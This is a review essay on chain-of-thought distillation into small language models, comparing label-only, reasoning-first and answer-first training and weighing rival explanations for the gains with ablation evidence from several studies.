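# Does chain-of-thought distillation teach small models to reason?

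## What is chain-of-thought distillation, and what needs explaining?

Chain-of-thought distillation trains a small language model, the student, on step-by-step reasoning written by a larger one, the teacher. It is usually compared with label-only training, in which the student sees the same questions and correct answers but no reasoning text. Students that also train on the reasoning often score higher, sometimes by a wide margin. Researchers still dispute why, and it is hard to establish the natural explanation, that the student has learned to reason.

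### Language models and their training

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word. In their example, after "So long and thanks for", the word "all" gets 0.44 and "the" gets 0.33. In practice, models predict tokens, which are words or parts of words. To write, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs again on the longer text. Its input therefore includes what it has already written, so reasoning written before an answer could, in principle, help produce that answer.

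A model's predictions depend on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Model size is usually measured by the number of parameters. The student models of 2022 and 2023 had at most 11 billion, and their teachers had 175 billion or more.

At each position in a training text, the model receives the true preceding tokens and assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.44 gives a loss of about 0.82, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss. Pretraining does this on an enormous body of text, and fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller, more specific set.

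Jurafsky and Martin explain that during training, the model always receives the correct preceding text rather than its own predictions. The student therefore has the teacher's reasoning available when it predicts the answer in training, but only its own reasoning at test time.

### The recipe and its loss

*Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (Ho, Schmid and Yun, 2022) sets out the procedure in three steps. First, the teacher receives each training question with the instruction to think step by step, and writes a rationale (usually a few sentences of reasoning) followed by an answer. Second, the researchers discard every sample whose final answer is wrong. Third, they fine-tune the student to produce the remaining rationales and answers when prompted with the questions. The procedure has hardly changed since, and *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from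 a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) still gives it as the general one.

Versions of the method differ mainly in how they prompt the teacher. In *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*, Magister, Mallinson and colleagues (2022) put the correct answer into the teacher's prompt so that the teacher could correct small mistakes in its reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, this raised the teacher's accuracy from 59.98% to 79.37%, which left more rationales to train on. With either prompt, faulty reasoning can get through because the filter checks only the final answer. On a task about working out calendar dates, Ho and colleagues found reasoning errors in 27.6% of the teacher samples that had the right answer, so even the original students trained on a fair amount of faulty reasoning.

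Write $q$ for the question, $r$ for the rationale and $a$ for the answer, with $r_t$ the rationale's $t$-th token and $r_{<t}$ the tokens before it. The loss for one training example, in the form that Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *HEAL*, give it, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{|r|} \log p(r_t \mid q, r_{<t}) \;-\; \sum_{k=1}^{|a|} \log p(a_k \mid q, r, a_{<k})$$

The first sum is the reasoning part, and the second is the answer part. Label-only training keeps just the answer part and drops $r$ from it.

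The rationale part usually has many more tokens than the answer part. In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) collected a set of rationales for multiple-choice questions that averaged 36.3 tokens, while the answer is a single letter. The student therefore mostly practises predicting the teacher's prose. Although the answer part conditions on both $q$ and $r$, the formula doesn't require the student to use $r$. The student can also lower the second sum by predicting the answer directly from the question.

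### Three formats, one question

QuaRel is a collection of 2,740 two-choice questions about how physical quantities compare. One question is whether (A) a nerd or (B) a bodybuilder, hired as a pitcher, could probably throw a baseball faster. In Wadhwa and colleagues' training data, the rationale begins "The answer is B because bodybuilders typically have more strength than nerds" and adds that this strength could make the throw faster. There are three common ways to build training text from this material.

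| Format | What the student trains to write | What it does at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning-first | The rationale about strength, then B | Writes a rationale, then the answer |
| Answer-first | B, then the rationale about strength | Writes the answer and can stop there |
| Separate tasks | B when the task is to answer; the rationale when the task is to explain | Does only the answering task |

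The loss above is for the reasoning-first format. In the answer-first format, the answer part becomes $-\log p(a \mid q)$, and the reasoning part predicts the rationale from the question and the answer. By the chain rule of probability, both orders factor the same joint probability of rationale and answer, but they train different factors. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the third format, which trains the answer and the rationale separately, each from the question alone. In the second and third formats, the student's written reasoning cannot influence its answer, because the student answers before writing any reasoning. Comparing the formats is therefore one of the main experimental tools in this field.

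In the running example, the teacher had already seen the right answer, and its rationale begins by stating it. A student trained on this text in the reasoning-first format commits to B at the fourth word, before it has mentioned anyone's strength. The worked examples in the teacher's prompts begin the same way, so the rationales throughout the data set probably do too. "Reasoning-first" therefore means something weaker here than in the recipe of Ho and colleagues, whose teacher had to reach the answer by itself.

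### The early gains

Interest in the method grew quickly with a few results from late 2022 and 2023. In *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation*, Li, Hessel and colleagues (2023) used the smallest of the student models below and sampled 30 rationales for each training question.

| Work | Student | Task | Label-only accuracy (%) | Accuracy with rationales (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | GPT-3, 6.7 billion | MultiArith (arithmetic word problems) | 15.00 | 33.33; 53.33 with up to 64 rationales per question |
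| Ho and colleagues | GPT-3, 6.7 billion | CommonsenseQA (five choices) | 76.17 | 56.76 |
| Magister and colleagues | T5 XXL, 11 billion | GSM8K | 8.11 | 21.99 |
| Li and colleagues | OPT, 1.3 billion | QuaRel | 59.0 | 83.8 |
| Li and colleagues | OPT, 1.3 billion | CommonsenseQA | 63.0 | 67.0 |

(Magister and colleagues describe their baseline in the text as label-only training, but one table caption calls it the model without fine-tuning.)

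These gains surprised people because prompting alone did not help models of this size. When Ho and colleagues asked the same 6.7-billion-parameter student to think step by step without fine-tuning, it scored 5% on MultiArith. But on five of twelve tasks, including CommonsenseQA, their student did worse when fine-tuned with one rationale per question than when trained only on labels. Li and colleagues saw a gain on CommonsenseQA even with one rationale per question, so the number of rationales does not explain the disagreement. The teacher may explain it, because the one Ho and colleagues used scored 61.75% on CommonsenseQA, well below what their student reached from labels alone.

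On other tasks, the number of rationales clearly mattered. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, Li and colleagues' student model scored 50.0% when trained with one rationale per question and 67.0% with thirty, compared with 60.2% when trained on labels alone. Thirty rationales per question also give the student far more text to train on, which is one reason to be careful about crediting the gain to the reasoning.

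Nearly all of these scores are in distribution, meaning that the test questions resemble the training questions. A student could do well on them by picking up regularities of the data set. Both groups also ran a few out-of-distribution tests, which are harder to pass this way because the questions deliberately differ from the training questions. Magister and colleagues trained a student to track whether a coin is still heads up, using examples of length two, and then tested it on longer ones. At length three, the student with rationales scored 86.70% and the baseline 13.10%. At length four, the student with rationales scored 70.50% and the baseline 73.80%. Guessing gets about half of these questions right, so the baseline's 13.10% means it had learned a rule that was systematically wrong at length three, and the gap at that length overstates the benefit of rationales. On a second task, joining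 the last letters of words, both students scored zero at both lengths. A student that had mastered a step and could repeat it would be expected to do better.

Li and colleagues got a cleaner result with film reviews that annotators had edited slightly, usually to flip the correct label. The student trained with rationales scored 92.0% on the edited reviews and the label-only student scored 81.6%, although the label-only student had done slightly better on the originals. On a task that neither student had trained on, the student with rationales scored 79.6% and the label-only student scored zero. But the label-only student scored zero because it gave answers outside the permitted set, so that comparison mostly reflects differences in output format.

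### Short rationales and long traces

The question of why distillation works now arises in two settings. The work so far belongs to the first, where rationales are a few sentences long and the tasks are mostly multiple-choice questions or simple word problems. The second arrived with reasoning models, which *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) defines as language models trained to write out explicit reasoning before they answer. DeepSeek-R1 is the standard example. This written reasoning is called a trace, and it can run to thousands of tokens, with false starts and checks. Distilling traces into small models has become the main approach, according to *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026).

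The recipe is almost unchanged. Researchers sample many traces per problem, keep those that end in the right answer, and fine-tune the student on them. But the problems are much harder. The baseball question needs a single comparison, and most readers will have answered it before reaching the options. Zhang and colleagues found that a 32-billion-parameter teacher failed all 64 attempts at about 13% of the problems on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. It is much less plausible that a small student solves problems like these by matching a word in the question to a word in the answer.

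Student models have also improved since 2022, when they could do almost nothing on these tasks before fine-tuning. Recent small models already have considerable reasoning ability before distillation. Kajitsuka and colleagues compared students of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters before and after distillation on five mathematics benchmarks, and found that distillation made them worse in most configurations. It usually did help on 15 puzzle-like tasks, which they had chosen because the teachers far outperformed the students on them. To show a gain, a distilled student therefore now has to outperform both a student trained only on labels and the same model before distillation.

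Because these settings differ so much, an explanation that holds for one-sentence rationales on two-choice questions may not hold for long traces on competition mathematics, and vice versa.

### Why a higher score is not enough

A distilled model can give a correct answer that contradicts its own reasoning, as in one of the sample outputs that Li and colleagues printed. The question asks what magnets may attract: clay pots, roofing nails, paper plates or plastic cutlery. Their distilled student wrote that magnets may attract some metals but none of the four items. It then answered roofing nails, which is correct and so counts as a success in an accuracy table.

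Li and colleagues warned that a right answer does not necessarily result from the process the rationale describes. They also reported many cases where a promising rationale ended in a wrong answer in its last few tokens. Crowdworkers who compared the student's rationales with those of a teacher-sized GPT-3 model preferred the student's 47% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from no preference. But this is weak evidence that the student's answers depend on its rationales, because a model trained to predict a teacher's prose should produce similar prose whether or not they do.

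The student may have learned to carry out the steps, but its higher accuracy on questions like the baseball one could also come from a richer training signal, extra text that merely prevents overfitting, a few words that link question to answer, or the extra computation from writing more tokens. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to scramble, move or replace the rationale and measure how much of the gain remains.

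## What are the rival explanations, and what does each predict?

The five explanations differ most in when the reasoning text helps the student. If the student has learned a procedure, or uses the extra tokens to compute, the text it writes before answering helps it at test time. If the reasoning text in the training data provided a richer signal, reduced overfitting or supplied useful words, the benefit is already in the student's parameters when training ends, and the student should do just as well when it answers directly.

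### Explanations that need text before the answer

Under procedure imitation, the student learns in training which step to write next, given the question and the steps so far. At test time, it writes each step from the question and its own earlier steps, and the last step determines the answer. *Hint Tuning* (2026) presents a recent version of this view, arguing that even traces with wrong final answers teach a model how to reason.

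Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, give the idea an exact form in a small mathematical setting. Their teacher's text is a record of gradient descent, which here solves a regression problem by correcting an estimate over and over. From an estimate $s_k$, the next one is

$$s_{k+1} = s_k - \frac{\eta}{L} X\left(X^\top s_k - y\right)$$

where the columns of $X$ are the $L$ example inputs, $y$ holds their outputs and $\eta$ sets the size of the correction. The student practises predicting $s_{k+1}$ from $s_k$ and the examples, but only for the first $K$ steps. At test time it works from its own estimates and continues past step $K$. A student that has learned the rule keeps matching gradient descent there. Takanami and Pehlevan also describe students that learned the rule imperfectly, whose errors pile up or multiply as the steps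 go on. So a student can imitate a procedure and still fail on longer problems.

Under the extra-computation explanation, the student also has to write before it answers, but the words it writes don't matter. A language model does a fixed number of processing steps for each token. If it writes 36 tokens before the answer, it runs 36 more times, and later runs can use what earlier ones calculated. The student still needs training to learn to use those runs. Wadhwa and colleagues test this explanation, which they take from earlier work in which language models improved when researchers added dummy tokens to their inputs.

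In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) object to calling intermediate tokens reasoning. They speculate in a footnote that the tokens are a scaffold that helps the model fit the solutions. This idea is compatible with the extra-computation explanation, but it is too vague to predict much by itself.

### Explanations that need only training

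According to the extra training signal explanation, a rationale teaches the student more than a label alone. The label for the baseball question is a single letter, which many wrong rules would also produce. To predict the rationale too, the student has to represent the fact that strength matters, and it can then use that representation when it answers. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest this explanation, which they call an "enriched training signal". The separate-task format of Hsieh and colleagues depends on something like it, because that student never writes reasoning when it answers.

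The idea is much older than these language models. Caruana (1997), in *Multitask Learning*, trained a neural network to rank pneumonia patients by risk of dying, so that doctors could decide whom to admit. The database also held 35 laboratory results, but hospitals usually obtain these only after admission, so the network could not use them as inputs. Caruana instead made the network predict them as extra outputs during training and ignored those predictions afterwards. In the answer-first format, the rationale is likewise an extra output that the model learns to predict during training and that can be ignored afterwards.

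Caruana lists several ways extra outputs can help. In "eavesdropping", the network learns a feature from another task because it is hard to learn from the main one, and can then use it for the main task. Extra outputs also help when labels are noisy, because a network that learns two tasks can average out some of the noise if both tasks depend on the same feature and their errors are independent.

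Wadhwa and colleagues proposed a narrower explanation for distillation, label-relevant cues. A few words that connect the question to the answer, such as "bodybuilders" and "strength", produce the benefit, so removing the sentences around them should not reduce it. On this account, the student learns stronger associations between certain questions and certain answers, but not necessarily how to derive the answer from the question.

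Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, had already found something similar in passages that human annotators marked as relevant to a label. Some marked words were far more useful for prediction than others, and deleting marked words hurt prediction more than adding irrelevant ones. They also discuss label leakage, in which an explanation gives away the label through something other than its meaning. In one of their data sets, annotators received different instructions for each label, so the form of an explanation could reveal the label. The baseball rationale is a cruder case of leakage, because it opens by stating the answer.

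### Regularisation in a strict sense

*Regularization for Deep Learning*, a draft textbook chapter, defines regularisation as strategies designed to reduce test error, even if they increase training error. That definition is too broad to make regularisation a rival to the other explanations, because it would cover Caruana's laboratory results and anything else that helps a model generalise.

If the added text is a regulariser in the strict sense, it lowers test error by limiting how closely the student fits its training answers, and it carries no information about the task. Weight decay is the standard example. It penalises large parameters during training, which leaves the student with a simpler function but no new knowledge.

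Extra targets can restrain a network in this way. Nakhleh (2024) trained small networks to predict random numbers alongside the real output. Although the random numbers contained nothing useful to learn, the function learned for the real output was smoother on average than with ordinary weight decay. A smoother function is not necessarily more accurate, and these were not language models, but the experiment shows that the strict version is possible.

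Many authors do not distinguish the two senses. *Auxiliary Tasks in Multi-task Learning* (2018) begins by saying that one task can use features learned for another, which is an informative effect, and a few lines later calls the extra tasks "a regularizer" because they restrict the parameters.

The same problem affects the main case for regularisation in language models. In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a student to rate the quality of conversations, replacing the teacher's explanations with random words. In one version the words came from the dictionary, which suits the strict sense. In another they came from the explanations in the training data, and so carried the task's vocabulary. A further version used only words from explanations that went with the same score, so the "noise" was bound to contain cues to the score. Shah and colleagues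 suggest that random words may act as noise regularisation, but a gain from any words except the dictionary ones could equally be due to the information they carry.

Caruana used a simple test to separate the two. Take the extra targets and reassign them at random among the training examples. Each example then has a real target that belongs to some other example. The overall distribution of targets is unchanged, so any purely restraining effect should survive, but the targets no longer carry information about their own examples. In Caruana's experiments the benefit disappeared. (Caruana calls this a shuffle test, but in the terms used here it is a swap, because the contents of each target stay in order.)

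*ALOHA* (2019), a paper on detecting malicious software, gave the network a nearly random extra target to test for regularisation. It also used a second copy of the main target to test whether extra targets merely speed up training, since the copy adds no new information but makes the network adjust its parameters more strongly.

### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what should happen to the gain over label-only training if a single explanation accounted for all of it. The extra-computation predictions assume that the altered text comes before the answer.

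| Change | Procedure imitation | Extra training signal | Regularisation | Label-relevant cues | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer comes first | Lost | Kept | Kept | Kept | Lost |
| Text is shuffled | Lost | Reduced | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Random words replace the text | Lost | Lost | Kept | Lost | Kept |
| Trace is swapped | Lost | Mostly lost | Kept | Lost | Kept |
| Filler tokens replace the text | Lost | Lost | Mostly lost | Lost | Kept |
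| Test problems get harder | Kept while the steps stay accurate | Reduced | Small at best | Lost once no single word settles the answer | Grows with the tokens written |

Replacing the trace with random words should preserve any regularising effect, but replacing it with filler tokens should not. A student soon learns to predict a token that is always the same, so its loss on that token falls to almost nothing and the regularising effect disappears. A trace swapped in from another problem may preserve a little of the extra training signal, because it still shows the student the vocabulary and style of the task.

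The extra training signal and label-relevant cues explanations make nearly identical predictions. Shuffling a rationale's words separates them only weakly, since it keeps every word and removes only the information in their order. A better test is to delete all but a handful of the words. If those words are enough to produce the whole gain, the cues explanation is the better one.

The predictions in the last row are the least certain. The gain is most likely to persist on harder problems if the student has learned to imitate a procedure, but imitation can also lead to failure there, as it did for Takanami and Pehlevan's imperfect students. Extra computation could help on problems that need more steps if the student has learned to use them.

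### What an ablation can show

If a student does just as well when researchers shuffle the rationales, word order was unnecessary for that student on that task, with the text in that position. If researchers keep only five words from each rationale and the gain remains, those words were sufficient in the same setting. Neither result shows how a student trained on intact rationales gets its answers, because two students can reach the same accuracy in different ways. A student that improves with only five words might have used the whole argument if it had been given one.

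The experimental setting can change the conclusion. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on synthetic word problems of up to 15 operations and tested them on problems of up to 23. Students trained on swapped traces answered 82% of the problems correctly in distribution but did little better than guessing on the longer ones. Someone who ran only the easier test might have concluded that the trace need not be about the problem.

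A loss of accuracy is harder to interpret than no loss, because the replacement text can itself do harm. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), students trained on reasoning that was cut off partway did worse than students trained with no reasoning. The missing text can't explain this, since the second group had no reasoning text at all. The first group probably learned to break off mid-thought. Similarly, a student trained on scrambled text in the reasoning-first format must write scrambled text at test time and then base its answer on it. Putting the altered text after the answer avoids this problem, so it gives a cleaner test of the explanations that depend only on training.

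Carton and colleagues point out a related problem with altering text at test time. A model trained without masked words may do badly simply because the input is unfamiliar, even if the masked words were useless.

Ablations of the training text also do not examine what happens inside the student. Caruana noted that knowing a benefit comes from information in the extra tasks does not explain how it arises. Similarly, Puduppully and colleagues point out that an invalid trace does not prove that the model did no useful reasoning internally. According to *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, earlier distillation studies vary what the student learns from but do not establish what its weights retain.

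### The controls an ablation needs

Both students should train on the same number of tokens, or the one with more text may do better just because it saw more. *Hint Tuning* compares a set of 1,000 traces with the 421 of them that reach the right answer. The full set is more than twice as large, and filtering also removed many of the longest traces. Without a third set the same size as the smaller one, the full set's advantage can't be attributed to the wrong-answer traces themselves.

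The weight on the answer loss also matters. If the training code averages the loss over all tokens, adding a 36-token rationale to a one-letter answer cuts the answer's share of the loss from 100% to less than 3%. The student then fits the answers less closely, which might reduce overfitting whatever the rationale contains. Fixed weights prevent this, as in *ALOHA*, where the main loss always has a weight of 1.0 and each extra loss a weight of 0.1.

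Researchers also need to tune the baseline. Caruana compared the best of several sizes of single-task network with a multitask network whose size was usually not optimised, which biases the comparison against multitask learning. Work on distillation is often less careful. Wadhwa and colleagues left most settings at their defaults because they cared only about relative performance, but a default can suit one training format better than another. Tuning is especially important for testing whether explanations act as a regulariser. Shah and colleagues' label-only students often began to overfit after one pass through the data, and they list a single learning rate and a single rate of dropout, a common regulariser, for their runs. If stronger ordinary regularisation let a label-only student match one trained on explanations, that would be good evidence that the explanations had helped only by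 reducing overfitting.

Finally, results vary with the random seed, which sets the order of the training examples, among other things. Caruana averaged over ten runs on the pneumonia data, and the *ALOHA* results cover five runs. Repeating runs is even more important when the test set is small. The 2025 AIME, one of the tests in *Hint Tuning*, has 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises a score by 3.3 percentage points.

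### Why several explanations can hold at once

One rationale can have several of these effects at once. The baseball rationale contains the word "strength", directs most of the student's training to something other than the letter B, and adds several dozen tokens before the end of the text. The effects can also work against each other, and an accuracy table shows only the net result. For example, a reasoning-first student may learn more from the rationale in training, then lose part of that gain through mistakes in the rationales it writes.

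Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, give a framework that makes the overlap precise. They treat training as a search for the parameters $\theta$ that are most probable given the inputs $X$ and labels $Y$:

$$p(\theta \mid X, Y) \propto p(Y \mid X, \theta)\, p(\theta)$$

A rationale can enter training as a target, an input or a prior. As a target, it joins $Y$, and the model learns to predict it. As an input, it joins $X$, and the model uses it to predict the label. As a prior, it changes $p(\theta)$, which describes the parameters that training favours before using any labels. The rationale is a target in the answer-first format, and in the reasoning-first format it is also an input to the answer. Regularisation in the strict sense is a prior that does not depend on what the text says.

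Hase and Bansal thought explanations were most promising as inputs. None of the studies they reviewed had improved task performance by using natural-language explanations as targets. This counts against the hypothesis that explanations help by providing extra training signal, at least for the human-written explanations of the time. In their synthetic task, a model had to decide which of two numbers was more frequent in a sequence, and the explanation told it which two to count. In the version of the paper published in 2022, a model that could look up explanations from training examples scored above 98%, while a model without explanations reached 87% with ten times as much training data.

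However, the roles are not always distinct, as a simple regression shows. Suppose a student models $y$ as $\theta x$ plus noise with variance 1, and starts from a normal prior on $\theta$ with mean 0 and variance 1. After seeing the single point $x=1$, $y=2$, its best estimate is $\theta = 1$. A teacher who wants the estimate to be 3 can add a second data point, $x=1$, $y=7$, which is a new target. The teacher can also leave the data alone and get the same estimate by moving the mean of the prior from 0 to 4. Hase and Bansal caution that the argument would need more work to cover neural language models. Where it does hold, the two students make the same best prediction for every input, so no accuracy test could show whether the teacher had supplied a target or a prior.

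## Does the student have to reason before it answers?

A student does not have to reason before it answers short multiple-choice questions. Students trained to answer first and explain afterwards keep the benefit of the rationales, and they usually score higher than students that reason first. Procedure imitation and extra computation both require text before the answer, so neither can explain most of the gain on these questions. The evidence is much weaker for multi-step mathematics, where few studies compare the two orders directly and the students tested could solve hardly any of the problems.

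### Moving the rationale behind the answer

Wadhwa and colleagues ran the most direct test. They used a teacher model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, to generate a rationale for each training question in three multiple-choice datasets, then trained three small students in the label-only, reasoning-first and answer-first formats. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Student | Label-only | Reasoning-first | Answer-first |
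|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | GPT-2 | 63.1 | 67.2 | 70.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | Phi-1.5 | 67.8 | 70.8 | 72.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | Gemma-2B | 68.5 | 70.6 | 72.6 |
| OpenBookQA | GPT-2 | 60.2 | 69.7 | 70.3 |
| OpenBookQA | Phi-1.5 | 56.8 | 63.5 | 72.5 |
| OpenBookQA | Gemma-2B | 58.2 | 65.9 | 68.9 |
| QuaRel | GPT-2 | 59.1 | 66.3 | 71.0 |
| QuaRel | Phi-1.5 | 76.8 | 80.0 | 81.4 |
| QuaRel | Gemma-2B | 73.4 | 74.9 | 78.2 |

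Compared with label-only training, reasoning-first training scored higher in all nine rows, by 5.0 points on average, and answer-first training scored 8.3 points higher on average. Some of the gaps between the two orders are too small to mean much alone. GPT-2's gap on OpenBookQA is only half a point, and with 500 test questions the sampling error is about two points. But answer-first training did better than reasoning-first in every row. Answer-first students give their answer before writing any reasoning, so any benefit they got from the rationales came from training.

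Wadhwa and colleagues also looked for differences inside the three GPT-2 students. GPT-2 passes each token through a stack of layers, and a tool called the tuned lens converts the state after any layer into probabilities for the next token. They applied it to questions that all three students answered correctly. In 80% of these cases, the answer-first student gave the right answer a probability above 0.6 from layer 32 onwards. The reasoning-first student reached that level at layer 39 and the label-only student at layer 44. This fits the idea that training on rationales had strengthened the link from question to answer. It can't explain the gap in accuracy, though, because they left out every question that some students got right and others got wrong.

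The reasoning-first students were probably at a disadvantage, because a teacher that already knows the answer can state it without deriving it. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much this can lower scores on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. It compares two pipelines that differed only in whether the model that wrote the reasoning knew the answer. When it did, the distilled student scored 16.2 points lower, mostly because the reasoning stated the answer early instead of deriving it. Instructing the model to derive the answer first recovered about two-thirds of the loss.

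The penalty may well be smaller for a two-line rationale about baseball than for a mathematical derivation. Still, answering first could have done better in the table partly because the rationales were poorly suited to teaching a student to reason first. Wadhwa and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with rationales from a teacher that had not seen the answers.

### Why reasoning first can cost accuracy

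*Distilling Reasoning Ability from Large Language Models with Adaptive Thinking* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared the two orders on twelve tasks, with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the teacher and GPT2-Large and T5-Large as students. Answer-first training did better in 18 of the 24 comparisons, worse in four and equally well in two. The teacher in this study also received the correct answer, so the same doubt applies.

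Their students did worse with reasoning-first training than with labels alone in 14 of the 24 cases, unlike those of Wadhwa and colleagues. On CommonsenseQA, GPT2-Large scored 52.7% with labels alone, 35.0% when it reasoned first and 56.4% when it answered first. Ho and colleagues had seen a similar fall on that dataset. The two placement studies agree that answering first is better, but not on whether reasoning first is better than training on labels alone.

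Chen and colleagues argue that a mistake in the rationale leads to a wrong answer. The teacher's rationale usually contains the answer, so during training the student learns to take the answer from the rationale and rely less on the question. At test time it has to write the rationale itself, and small models often go off topic. In one example, most of the student's rationale is about Palm Beach International Airport, which doesn't help answer the question. Their attention maps, which show the earlier tokens a model draws on, fit this account. When a reasoning-first student produced its answer, nearly all the heavily weighted tokens were in the rationale.

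Attention is only a rough guide to what influences an output. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) checks this more directly in a student distilled for medical exam questions. It measures the probability of the model's eventual answer before any reasoning and again after each step. Distillation lowered the starting probability from 0.75 to 0.64 and the average lowest probability during reasoning from 0.69 to 0.49. The distilled student was therefore doing more than picking an option and then justifying it. Its answer was less settled at the start, which leaves more room for the reasoning steps to improve or worsen it.

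A little arithmetic shows when the risk is worth taking. Suppose a student answers directly with accuracy $d$. If it reasons first, it writes a sound rationale with probability $s$, then answers correctly with probability $p$ after a sound rationale and $q$ after a faulty one. Reasoning first pays when

$$s\,p + (1-s)\,q > d$$

Suppose a sound rationale always leads to the right answer ($p = 1$). On five-choice questions that the student answers directly with accuracy $d = 0.56$, and where a faulty rationale leaves it guessing ($q = 0.2$), reasoning first helps only if more than 45% of its rationales are sound. On word problems that the student gets right only 6% of the time when answering directly, and never after a faulty rationale, reasoning first helps even if only 7% of its rationales are sound. On this simple model, the student should usually answer easy questions directly and reason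 first on hard problems.

Chen and colleagues also claim that a rationale after the answer works as an "error amplifier". They argue that when the student gets the answer wrong, its rationale has to justify that answer and so drifts further from the teacher's, and the higher loss makes training concentrate on that question. Training doesn't work this way, because the student always receives the correct answer before it predicts the rationale, so its own wrong answer never enters the loss. They did observe a widening gap in loss between questions the student got right and those it got wrong, but questions the student understands poorly would produce that gap anyway.

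### Rationales used only in training

Hsieh and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that a student can benefit from rationales without writing any at test time. Their reason was practical. A model that takes a rationale as an input needs a large model to supply one for every new question, which defeats the purpose of having a small model. They chose the separate-task format instead. A prefix on the question tells the student which task to do, and the loss is

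$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the weight of the rationale task. Each term is averaged separately, so a long rationale does not outweigh a one-word answer simply by being longer.

The teacher was PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, and the smallest student was a T5 model with 220 million. On e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, this student needed only 12.5% of the training examples to beat a student trained on all of them with labels only. It needed 25% on ANLI, a harder test of the same kind, 75% on CommonsenseQA, and 80% on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems. The method reduces the number of examples but not the amount of text, because each example now includes a rationale that PaLM had to write. The reduction was smallest on SVAMP, the only arithmetic dataset, where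 one would expect written steps to matter most.

Chen and colleagues object that separating the tasks cuts the connection between a rationale and its answer. But the separation made little difference in their own tests. Both students scored within three points of plain answer-first training on the four tasks where the paper compared it with the separate-task format.

### How text after an answer can change the answer

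In training, a rationale that comes after the answer can still affect it in two ways.

One way training on rationales can affect the student's answers is through shared parameters. The student uses the same parameters at every position in a text. If training adjusts them to better predict "strength" in an explanation of the baseball question, the student will also use the adjusted parameters to process the next question and produce its answer. This works even in the separate-task format, where the answer and the rationale never appear in the same text.

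The other way is through attention, which lets a model use its calculations from earlier positions. When an answer-first student predicts a word in the rationale, it can use the state from which it predicted "B". The loss on that word then depends partly on the earlier state, so training also adjusts the calculation that produced that state. A state used to predict both "B" and the explanation of B may end up containing more information about strength than one used only to predict "B".

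Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write this out. Imagine that each position $i$ had its own copy $\theta_i$ of the parameters, and let $\ell_j$ be the loss at position $j$. Because the copies are in fact all the same, the gradient that training follows is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j$$

The terms with $j = i$ train each position to make its own prediction, and those with $j > i$ train it to help with later ones. In the answer-first format, $i$ could be the position that predicts B and $j$ any position in the rationale.

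Wu and colleagues tested how much the terms with $j > i$ matter by training models without them. In one artificial task, the model had to compute a value at one position that was useful only at later ones. Small models trained in the ordinary way had losses between 0.003 and 0.096. Models trained without those terms had losses of about 1.0 to 1.3, roughly as bad as always answering zero. On ordinary text, removing the terms made little difference to models like GPT-2, but a noticeable difference at 2.8 billion parameters.

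The students in both placement studies are smaller than that, so shared parameters may account for most of their gain. This is a guess, because the models in that experiment learned from ordinary text rather than from answers followed by explanations. Removing the same terms while training an answer-first student would test it, but neither Wadhwa and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tried this.

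### Training on the justification alone

Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026), in *Post-Reasoning*, remove the answer from the loss altogether. The model sees the question and the correct answer, and it trains only on the justification that follows:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{|r|} \log p(r_t \mid q, a, r_{<t})$$

Any improvement in the model's answers has to come indirectly, through shared parameters or attention. Sin and colleagues trained ten models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on about 3,500 math problems, with justifications that each model wrote itself, and tested them on nine benchmarks.

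Their headline figures combine two effects, the first of which needs no training. They told models to state the final answer immediately, either alone or followed by a justification. Asking for a justification raised accuracy in 84.6% of 117 combinations of model and benchmark, although the answer still came first. The parameters had not changed, so only the wording of the request could have made the difference. They report an average relative gain of 15.6%, but many of the starting scores were very low. On one set of Harvard-MIT competition problems, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model doubled its score from 1.44% to 2.88%. Across the ten models they later trained, the average gain from the request was about 2.1 percentage points.

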